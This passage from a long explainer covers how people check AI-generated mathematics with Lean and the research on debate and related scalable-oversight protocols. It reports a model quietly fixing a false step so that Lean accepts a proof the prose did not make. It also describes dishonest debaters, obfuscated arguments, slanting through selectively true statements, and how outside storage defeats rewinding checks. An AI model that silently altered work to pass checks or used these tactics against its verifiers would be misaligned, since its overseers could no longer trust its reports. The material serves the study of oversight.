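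The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Until recently, few people would have tried to formalise a paper of that length. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, in which case 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, or more than sixty years of full-time work. The 17 hours are elapsed time for a system that may have run many agents at once. Even so, formalisation now takes far less time, which makes formal proof practical for results that would never have had one before.

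OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains the Lean code. Its main theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. A second theorem is a similar result for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space. The two theorems correspond to statements C and D in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem.

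As Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to check that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. It would be easy to misstate a theorem of this form. Suppose the Lean definition of a solution required the fluid to start at rest, whatever the initial data. Any initial data with moving fluid would then have no solution, and the theorem would be trivially true. The kernel would still accept the proof, so an expert would have to catch the mistake by reading the definition.

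### A valid Lean proof of something else

A month after the announcement, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the code was not a faithful translation. They begin with the student's polynomial. Suppose that, instead of the proof above, she writes that the roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, and concludes that

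p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0

because both factors are non-negative when x is at least −1. The factorisation is false. At x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1.

Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model replaced the false factorisation with the correct one without saying so, and Lean therefore accepted the proof. That helps someone who wants to know whether p(x) can be negative, but a teacher who gave the student full marks because "her proof" passed Lean would be making a false acceptance.

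OpenAI's paper contains more technical mismatches. Lemma 8.6 is about functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. It involves an operator N that gives a function's rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹, which reverses N. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper's bound is

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

and the closest result in the Lean code amounts to

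‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where the constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code uses m + 5.

Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers. Reversing N can amplify a wave by a factor of roughly |k|. With four extra derivatives, the paper's proof gets terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for their sum over all frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses a general result about waves that makes the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. Its bound is weaker because that derivative can make the right-hand side much larger. For a pattern that repeats 1,000 times across the torus, an extra derivative multiplies the size by 2π × 1,000, or about 6,300.

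The difference may not matter for the final theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The paper's short argument for m + 4 may also be correct. But it hasn't been checked in Lean, so a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't rely on the formal proof for the printed bound.

The other main example is an estimate of how pressure contributes to the difference between two solutions. The paper's bound depends on one measure of that difference. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof uses a different argument and does not use a theorem that the paper cites.

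Bastounis and colleagues also showed both passages to GPT-6 Astra, which took a little over three minutes to describe each mismatch. A model can evidently help with this kind of checking, but the researchers had told it which passages to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes theorem, and they do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. They object to treating the code as evidence for the 166-page paper, which they think needs the same peer review as any other. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI answers that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem. OpenAI's repository promises formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not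 include every step of its argument. But if there are two proofs, Lean has not checked the one that people are trying to read.

The mismatch results from how autoformalisation usually works. A model writes a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, runs it through Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the original argument, and if that argument contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to finish. Asking a model to translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that translation, as with the Hungarian letter.

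### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. In their example, an author takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but the text makes sense only if n* exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, it does not, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n.

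A Lean translation can still pass the proof check. Lean's library has a function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With this function, n* becomes 0 and r becomes 1, so the identity becomes 4 = 4. The kernel accepts a theorem about the number 1, although the original sentence was about a number that does not exist.

To rule this out, a translator would need to know whether n* exists. Even for one value of n, finding out whether the equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem. An imaginary computer that could look up whether any given program halts could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n with no solution. But if every n has a solution, that search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, even this computer cannot decide for every polynomial whether n* exists. They make the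 problem harder still, with no upper limit, by nesting more "for every" and "there is" conditions in the definition. On this basis, they state that faithful autoformalisation is harder than the halting problem.

This is a worst-case result about an endless family of texts, and it has little bearing on whether an expert can check one short theorem. A referee who saw the definition of n* would ask the author to prove that the number exists, and would send the paper back if she couldn't. The impossibility proof assumes a translator that must always either translate faithfully or report that no faithful translation is possible. The proof doesn't apply to a translator that may reply "I don't know". The translator could also write "if n* exists" into the Lean theorem, where a reader would see the assumption. The Navier–Stokes theorem is a single statement made of standard concepts, and specialists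 can check its definitions one at a time.

They do have to know Lean well, because its library gives default values to many expressions that have no meaning in ordinary mathematics. For example, 1/0 is 0, and the derivative of a function is 0 at any point where the function is not differentiable. A careless definition of a fluid's motion could therefore admit functions that are not smooth. Anyone comparing the Lean theorem with the Clay Institute's text has to look for such cases.

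A project at Meta gives more practical grounds for concern. In the spring of 2026, its researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successes in the algebraic geometry folder were already in Lean's library. The project checked its translations for faithfulness, but other AI models did most of the checking. The users' comments come from a discussion thread about particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. They do show that a model can mistranslate a theorem's statement, which is worse than mistranslating its proof because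 the check then doesn't establish even that the original theorem is true.

Size makes such errors harder to catch. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Because the kernel checks the proof, a reader who cares only about that theorem needs to read only its statement and the definitions it depends on, but someone who wants a library of reusable results has to check every statement they intend to use.

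### Hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI had already released ten formally verified results in August, on problems where it said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument. The manuscripts total 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

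On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

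Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn (0.4%), but this is weak evidence of how many are wrong, because nobody could have read them all in a day. A formal proof would probably have exposed the sign error, since the kernel rejects any step that fails. But as the polynomial example shows, a model might have corrected the sign in Lean and left the error in the prose.

Some mathematicians were still impressed. The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says of one of the proofs that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal". Others worried about how the flood of papers would affect peer review and the value of graduate study. Hindustan Times describes the papers from recent months as almost impenetrable to human minds. When leading mathematicians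 met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many criticised the laboratories. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told the meeting that the laboratories were doing only part of the job.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another of the Clay Institute's problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but not of the mass gap. Its announcement, which the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the prose proof to 9 September. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI waited to announce it until after finishing the Lean version on 16 October.

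The company did not publish the 1,147-page prose proof, but gave the material to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version matched the prose. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they added that they did "not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

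The theorem's statement needed more work than its proof. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean accepted the weaker theorem because it was valid. The physicists had to write stronger tests of their own, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, which a proof checker would not catch either.

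Woit argues that the result still falls short of what the Clay Institute asked for. To build such a theory, mathematicians can start in a finite region of space and let the region grow. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of growing regions leads to a limit, but other sequences might lead to different limits. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has no limit, but taking every second term gives a limit of either 0 or 1. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official problem description excludes existence proofs by compactness unless they also establish further properties of the limit. He thinks OpenAI has not established these properties.

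The committee judged that the model had solved the existence half of the problem, according to Mint. Committee member Arthur Jaffe wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, who called the proof a "very important milestone". The committee is therefore well placed to judge what the description means, but its statement of 25 November does not answer Woit's objection. The two sides disagree about whether the theorem is the one the problem requires, but neither disputes the Lean proof, so running the code again won't settle the disagreement.

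On the same day, the committee released all the remaining material, including the 1,147 pages, after many people had criticised the secrecy. It marked each newly released item as unassessed. The material also covers two related theories, and in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* Woit described the assessments of those parts as highly incomplete. By the end of November 2026, the committee had checked the Lean theorem for pure Yang–Mills theory, but people outside the small group that first received the long prose proof had barely begun to read it.

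### Proofs that experts cannot yet follow

Mathematicians have had to decide what to do with a theorem they believe but do not understand. Henry Yuen describes one such case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved that the chance of simultaneously winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows. He left open whether it falls exponentially, and an OpenAI model later proved that it does. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is supposed to be a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it. He found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

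Yuen is in a similar position to a grandmaster faced with the 549-move endgame, except that he is more likely to learn something by studying the proof. He could already see that it starts where his own paper stopped and gets further with techniques from neighbouring fields. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on related fluid equations, called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They obtained a Lean-verified proof of their result and had planned a more elegant write-up, but published early because OpenAI had heard about their progress. They held back a further result because its Lean verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

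A Lean proof can justify the effort of working through an unreadable paper. Woit, who is scathing about the Yang–Mills release, grants that an AI-generated paper with a Lean-verified proof of something new and important contains something worthwhile and may be worth the trouble of understanding. Without such a proof, a reader could spend months on a paper before finding that it was wrong. The Lean code can also be a starting point for analysis. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own prose explanations of it. Those explanations also need checking, for the reasons Bastounis and colleagues give.

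If nobody does this work, how much is lost depends on why people wanted the proof. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it straight away. But in September 2026, 25 Fields medalists initiated a declaration arguing that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. The kernel can't be used to judge a theorem's importance either, since it accepts 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as the Navier–Stokes theorem.

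Formal proof is useful for overseeing AI mainly because it lets a person accept a theorem from a model far more capable than she is, as long as she can read and judge the theorem's statement. It works only for claims that somebody can state precisely. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala explains that the Yang–Mills problem suited a language model because the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. But physicists have not agreed on what there is to prove in quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, so they have no theorem to give to Lean.

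## Debate and other ways of questioning the author

Most useful text contains claims that nobody could state as theorems in Lean. But the model that wrote a text is usually still available to answer questions about it, and a checker who can ask questions can confirm more than a checker who can only read.

Suppose a woman claims that she can tell two brands of mineral water apart, but her husband can't taste any difference. Nothing she writes can prove her claim, because she could write the same thing if she were wrong. So he tosses a coin to choose a brand and pours a glass of it, both out of her sight, then asks her which it is. If she can't tell them apart, she has an even chance of guessing right each time, and her chance of guessing 20 glasses in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she names all 20 correctly, her husband can be confident of her claim, although he still can't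 tell the waters apart himself.

Complexity theorists call such a procedure an *interactive proof*. A powerful but untrusted *prover* answers questions from a weaker *verifier*, who then accepts or rejects the claim. The husband could manage alone because he knew the right answer to each of his questions. Someone who asks a model to review a merger usually doesn't know which questions to ask, or what the right answers are. One proposal is to have a second model look for the weak points.

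### Narrowing a dispute to one point

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models by having them argue in front of a human judge. Both models answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, and the verdicts serve as the training signal. So after training, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

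In their example, a user asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user can check this, though he might not have thought of the passport or the faster service himself. The models follow a single line of argument, so the debate stays short even when a full comparison would be very long. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bob had a good answer to Alaska.

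Debaters can also narrow a dispute about a calculation that is too long for the judge to repeat. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range the same way.

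| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 49 |

Alice is now committed to claiming that 49 is prime. The judge notices that 49 is 7 × 7, so Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. For a count of the primes below about a billion (2³⁰), the same procedure takes 30 rounds. But Bob has to know which half is wrong in each round, so he must be able to count the primes correctly himself.

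### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long the program takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, many other problems. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Complexity theorists write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

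With a certificate, the answer to a question q is "yes" if there is some text that makes the judge H accept. In a debate, Bob can reply, and Alice's case has to survive every reply:

the answer is "yes" ⟺ ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and the x's are the moves, starting with Alice's. The replies let the judge check some claims that have no known short certificate. For example, if Alice claims that a school has no valid exam timetable, Bob can refute her by producing one. If he can't, and he is strong enough to find one if it exists, the judge can believe her.

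The 549-move chess endgame can be debated in a similar way, with Alice playing White, Bob playing Black, and a judge who only has to know the rules. If Alice forces mate, this proves that the position is a win for White if Bob played perfectly, but is only evidence of it if he is merely a good player.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and colleagues present their complexity results only as analogies, and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In practice, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical claim. If a false answer is easier to defend than to expose, training will reward the model that gives it.

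Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters with opposed answers chose which pixels to reveal. It matters that the debaters couldn't invent pixels. The researchers point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin. Similarly, debaters arguing about the report on bird counts would need something like the field notes to settle whether anyone had counted the birds.

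### How much the judge has to inspect

Human time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this in bits. They consider questions that a *circuit* can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the circuit has s gates, there is a debate in which the judge inspects at most

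log₂ s + 3

bits. Alice first writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her calculation or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then Alice's values for its output and its two inputs, which takes three more. If she has written that the AND of 1 and 0 is 1, she loses. If the gate is correct, Bob loses. An honest Bob can always find a wrong gate when Alice's final answer is wrong, because correct gates would have led to the correct answer. For a circuit with a billion gates, log₂ s is just under 30, so the judge inspects about 33 bits.

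No debate can do much better, since a judge needs at least log₂ n bits for any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input. But 33 bits may still take a long time to judge. The figure leaves out the billion values Alice has to write down, and the theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also treats every bit as equally easy to inspect. Anyone can look up what an AND gate should output. If the last point in dispute is whether a contract clause is enforceable, the answer is still a single bit, but a lawyer may need a week to find it. The judge would also have to learn what the disputed point means, which could require reading much of the surrounding text. And somebody must first express the question as a circuit, which nobody knows how to do for "Is this a good business plan?"

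### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half was wrong. But a dishonest Alice can split her claim so that he can't tell.

Let N be the product of two 1,000-digit primes that neither debater knows. A quick test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of N. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor N, which is practically impossible. He can only guess, and if he guesses wrong, Alice will be defending a true claim.

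Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* in 2020, after it came up in experiments. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, the honest debater can say only that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

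The judge can't simply accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. But if the judge ignores the complaint, bad arguments win. For N, he could skip the debate and run the quick test himself, but there is no quick test for whether a 300-page study of a drug reaches the right conclusion.

One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, as she does with the gates of the circuit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols like this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest debater needs only polynomially many steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. In the 2018 version, the honest debater might also have needed exponentially many. But writing everything out takes a lot of work. For a large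 change to a program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice keep splitting her claims but change what Bob has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, he estimates how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

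1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the procedure on that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw in the other's work. Suppose he gives each of Alice's 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. He then expects one range to contain a divisor, which is enough to show that N isn't prime. To beat him, Alice has to find a probability that is clearly wrong. The 99.9% figure is almost exactly right for nearly every range. It is badly wrong for the range that contains a divisor, but she doesn't know which one that is. Her trick no longer works because she now has to find the flaw.

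Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs comparable computing power and wins on average over many questions. He may still lose on a particular question.

As a result, an honest prover can lose even with a correct argument. Suppose N really is prime, and an honest Alice gives the same argument about the same 1,000 ranges. A dishonest Bob can again give each subclaim a probability of 99.9%. The correct figure is 100%, but the difference is too small for Alice to win on any one subclaim, and together the differences are enough to defeat her claim. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from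 obfuscated ones.

Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may have several to choose from. For a prime, she could drop the argument about ranges and supply a certificate of primality, which the judge can check directly. For software, she could supply enough tests to make a strong case even if Bob doubts any single test. Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the protocol will reject those claims.

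The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who found and fixed the error are now among its authors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists further problems. The proof that an honest prover can win requires her to estimate probabilities accurately so she knows which subclaim to pick. Unlike the debaters in 2018, the estimator also can't offer counterarguments.

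### Evidence that can survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. After Alice splits her claim, Bob can dispute one of the subclaims or object that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them. If he shows that it is, she loses.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. She says 66 of them do. If the real number is 49 or fewer, she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a lie, and 16 random picks will miss all the lies less than 1% of the time. But if Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single lie could be enough to create the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him reject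 her argument instead.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 for the 66 papers. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can choose among her subclaims with suitable probabilities and have at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Alice can defend a disputed paper by splitting that claim too, so the debate may continue for several levels. With d levels, Bob's chance of following false claims all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat the debate roughly ρᵈ times to be fairly sure of catching her. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates. If she splits every claim into 99 parts, checking all the parts at the fifth level would take about 9.5 billion checks.

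This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But it covers the same class of arguments, so a conclusion that depends on one fragile step still fails. A program with 10,000 functions has a security hole if any one of them does. If Alice claims that the program has none because each function is safe, Bob can object that a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and she loses even if the program is secure.

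Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural where people have to make fuzzy judgments, since an argument that needs every judgment to be right deserves suspicion. That seems right for the 99 papers. A mathematical proof can also fail at a single step, but Lean can check every step without fuzzy judgment. A claim about the safety of a bridge or a bank's software, however, may combine the two difficulties, because it depends on every part and nobody can state all the requirements precisely.

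A cleverer protocol could also help only so much. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that asks people for judgments, without assumptions about how they reach them, needs about ρᵈ questions. To do better, researchers would have to make such assumptions.

### Human judgment as an oracle

A debate also needs an honest debater who can win. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the two models may not be equally capable, and that both may be untruthful. They ask what a verifier can learn by questioning a single model that might be lying.

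Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method turns the computation into polynomials, and the verifier tests the prover's claims about them at random points. The verifier has to know the rules of the computation, because it needs a formula in which it can replace true-or-false values with other numbers, such as 7. It has no such formula for a lawyer's judgment of whether a clause is fair.

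In the theory of oversight, human judgment is an *oracle*, a source that answers questions without revealing how it works. A proof method *relativises* if it still works when the prover and verifier can both consult an oracle, whatever the oracle. The method that uses polynomials doesn't relativise, but debate does, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one question and put it to the oracle.

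With a single prover, efficient checking is impossible in general. Suppose a computation uses a lawyer's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A single false answer reverses the output. If the lawyer's answers follow no pattern, a verifier who has checked 999 of them still can't tell what the output should be, and the prover can offer no other evidence about the last one. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this kind by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out any efficient method that works for all oracle computations. In a debate, an honest Bob could point to the false answer.

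Chen and colleagues get round the impossibility by considering only *robust* computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a model reads a company's records, and its conclusion depends on many small judgments that an expert could make. If reaching a wrong conclusion would require more than 5% of the reported judgments to be false, the verifier can pick some at random and ask the expert about those. The chance that t random checks find nothing wrong is then less than

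(1 − 0.05)ᵗ

If a wrong conclusion requires 5% of the model's judgments to be false, a verifier who checks 90 at random has about a 1% chance of missing every false one. Ninety checks are enough whether the model made 10,000 judgments or ten million, because the number needed depends on the share that must be false. If that share were only 0.1%, the verifier would need about 4,600 checks for the same assurance.

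Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five experts will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same textbook, asking five is no better than asking one.

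### Restoring the model to an earlier state

Random checks work only if the prover can't change its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could wait for each question and answer that one truthfully. The verifier could ask for all the answers in advance, but the list might be too long to read. Cryptographic methods can commit the prover to a list without sending it, but they require extra computation and rely on unproven assumptions about what an attacker can compute.

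In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the prover being a program, whose state can be saved and restored. The model first runs the computation and prepares a record of the oracle's answers and all the intermediate values. It encodes this record redundantly, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. The verifier then saves the model's state, asks for one symbol of the encoded record, restores the saved state and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to what they reveal.

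The verifier uses some of the questions to test whether the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. He then picks some of the oracle's answers at random, recovers them from the record and asks the oracle the same questions himself. If any answer differs, he rejects the output. For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that a cheating prover, however powerful, succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the whole procedure makes that probability as small as the verifier likes.

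The proof requires that restoring the saved state erases the model's memory of earlier questions. If the model has any storage outside the saved state, the guarantee fails. This condition is easy to meet for a model on an isolated machine, but much harder for an agent that works with files, websites and other agents.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on the digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a program that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether it would identify the digit as, say, a 5. The computation ran the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. The number of sets ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and this number barely changed as the computation grew. In these votes, a wrong result typically required about 31% of the oracle's answers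 to be false, so 76 random checks would miss every false answer less than once in a trillion attempts.

Saving queries matters most when each one takes a lot of time or effort to answer, as it would if the oracle were a person. Here the answers came from a table computed in advance. The verifier was slower than running the whole computation directly until the computation made about seven million queries. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

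The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the task didn't need it. As Guan and colleagues note, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels, as a pollster estimates a vote. The prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or when earlier answers determine later questions. The researchers also chose 50 images on which the vote was fairly one-sided, so the results don't show how many real tasks are robust.

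### Mistakes that the judges share

All these methods test a model's output against human judgment or another oracle, so they can't show that the oracle itself is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, explicitly assumes "good human input". This means that people's answers must reward correct claims reliably enough across the questions they are asked to judge.

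Suppose the judges were European physicians in 1750 and the question was whether to bleed a patient with a fever. A model that recommended bleeding could win, since most of the physicians believed in it. Random checks would find no false answers, because the model would be reporting the physicians' opinions accurately. Robustness protects against scattered mistakes, but this mistake was nearly universal. A model arguing against bleeding might still win if it could move the dispute to something the physicians could judge correctly, such as survival rates with and without bleeding, but it would need records that few hospitals kept.

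The same safety case allows for some mistakes by the trained system, but the developer must show that mistakes at that rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome. A developer could plausibly show this for a system that summarises articles. It is much harder to show for a system that could cause a disaster with a single decision, and debate can't supply that part of the argument.

### True statements made for another purpose

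A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose a hospital asks two models to debate whether a drug is safe, and the drug is in fact safe. Alice, the model defending the drug, can choose from many true statements. If Alice has some reason to favour the drug's manufacturer, she can choose the ones that also make a competitor look careless. She wins without lying, but the judge is left with a worse opinion of the competitor, which the hospital hadn't asked about.

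Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in a version of the 2023 protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so the debater can report probabilities that are slightly too high or too low without losing. One such report conveys almost nothing, but a thousand that err in the same direction can convey a good deal about a matter that was not in dispute. In their model, the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though each report passes the accuracy check.

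Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the verifier looks for a persistent lean over several rounds as well as checking each report. This makes more work for the verifier and limits what a debater can do without losing, but it still leaves the debater some freedom. The remedy applies to numerical reports, where the verifier can measure a lean, but there is no correct value to compare with a debater's choice of which true things to say about a drug company.

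## What critic and judge models catch

In theory, debate works if one model can find the other's mistakes and the judge can recognise a mistake once a debater points to it. Researchers have tested how well real models and people do this, as well as simpler arrangements such as a single critic model or a panel of judge models.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

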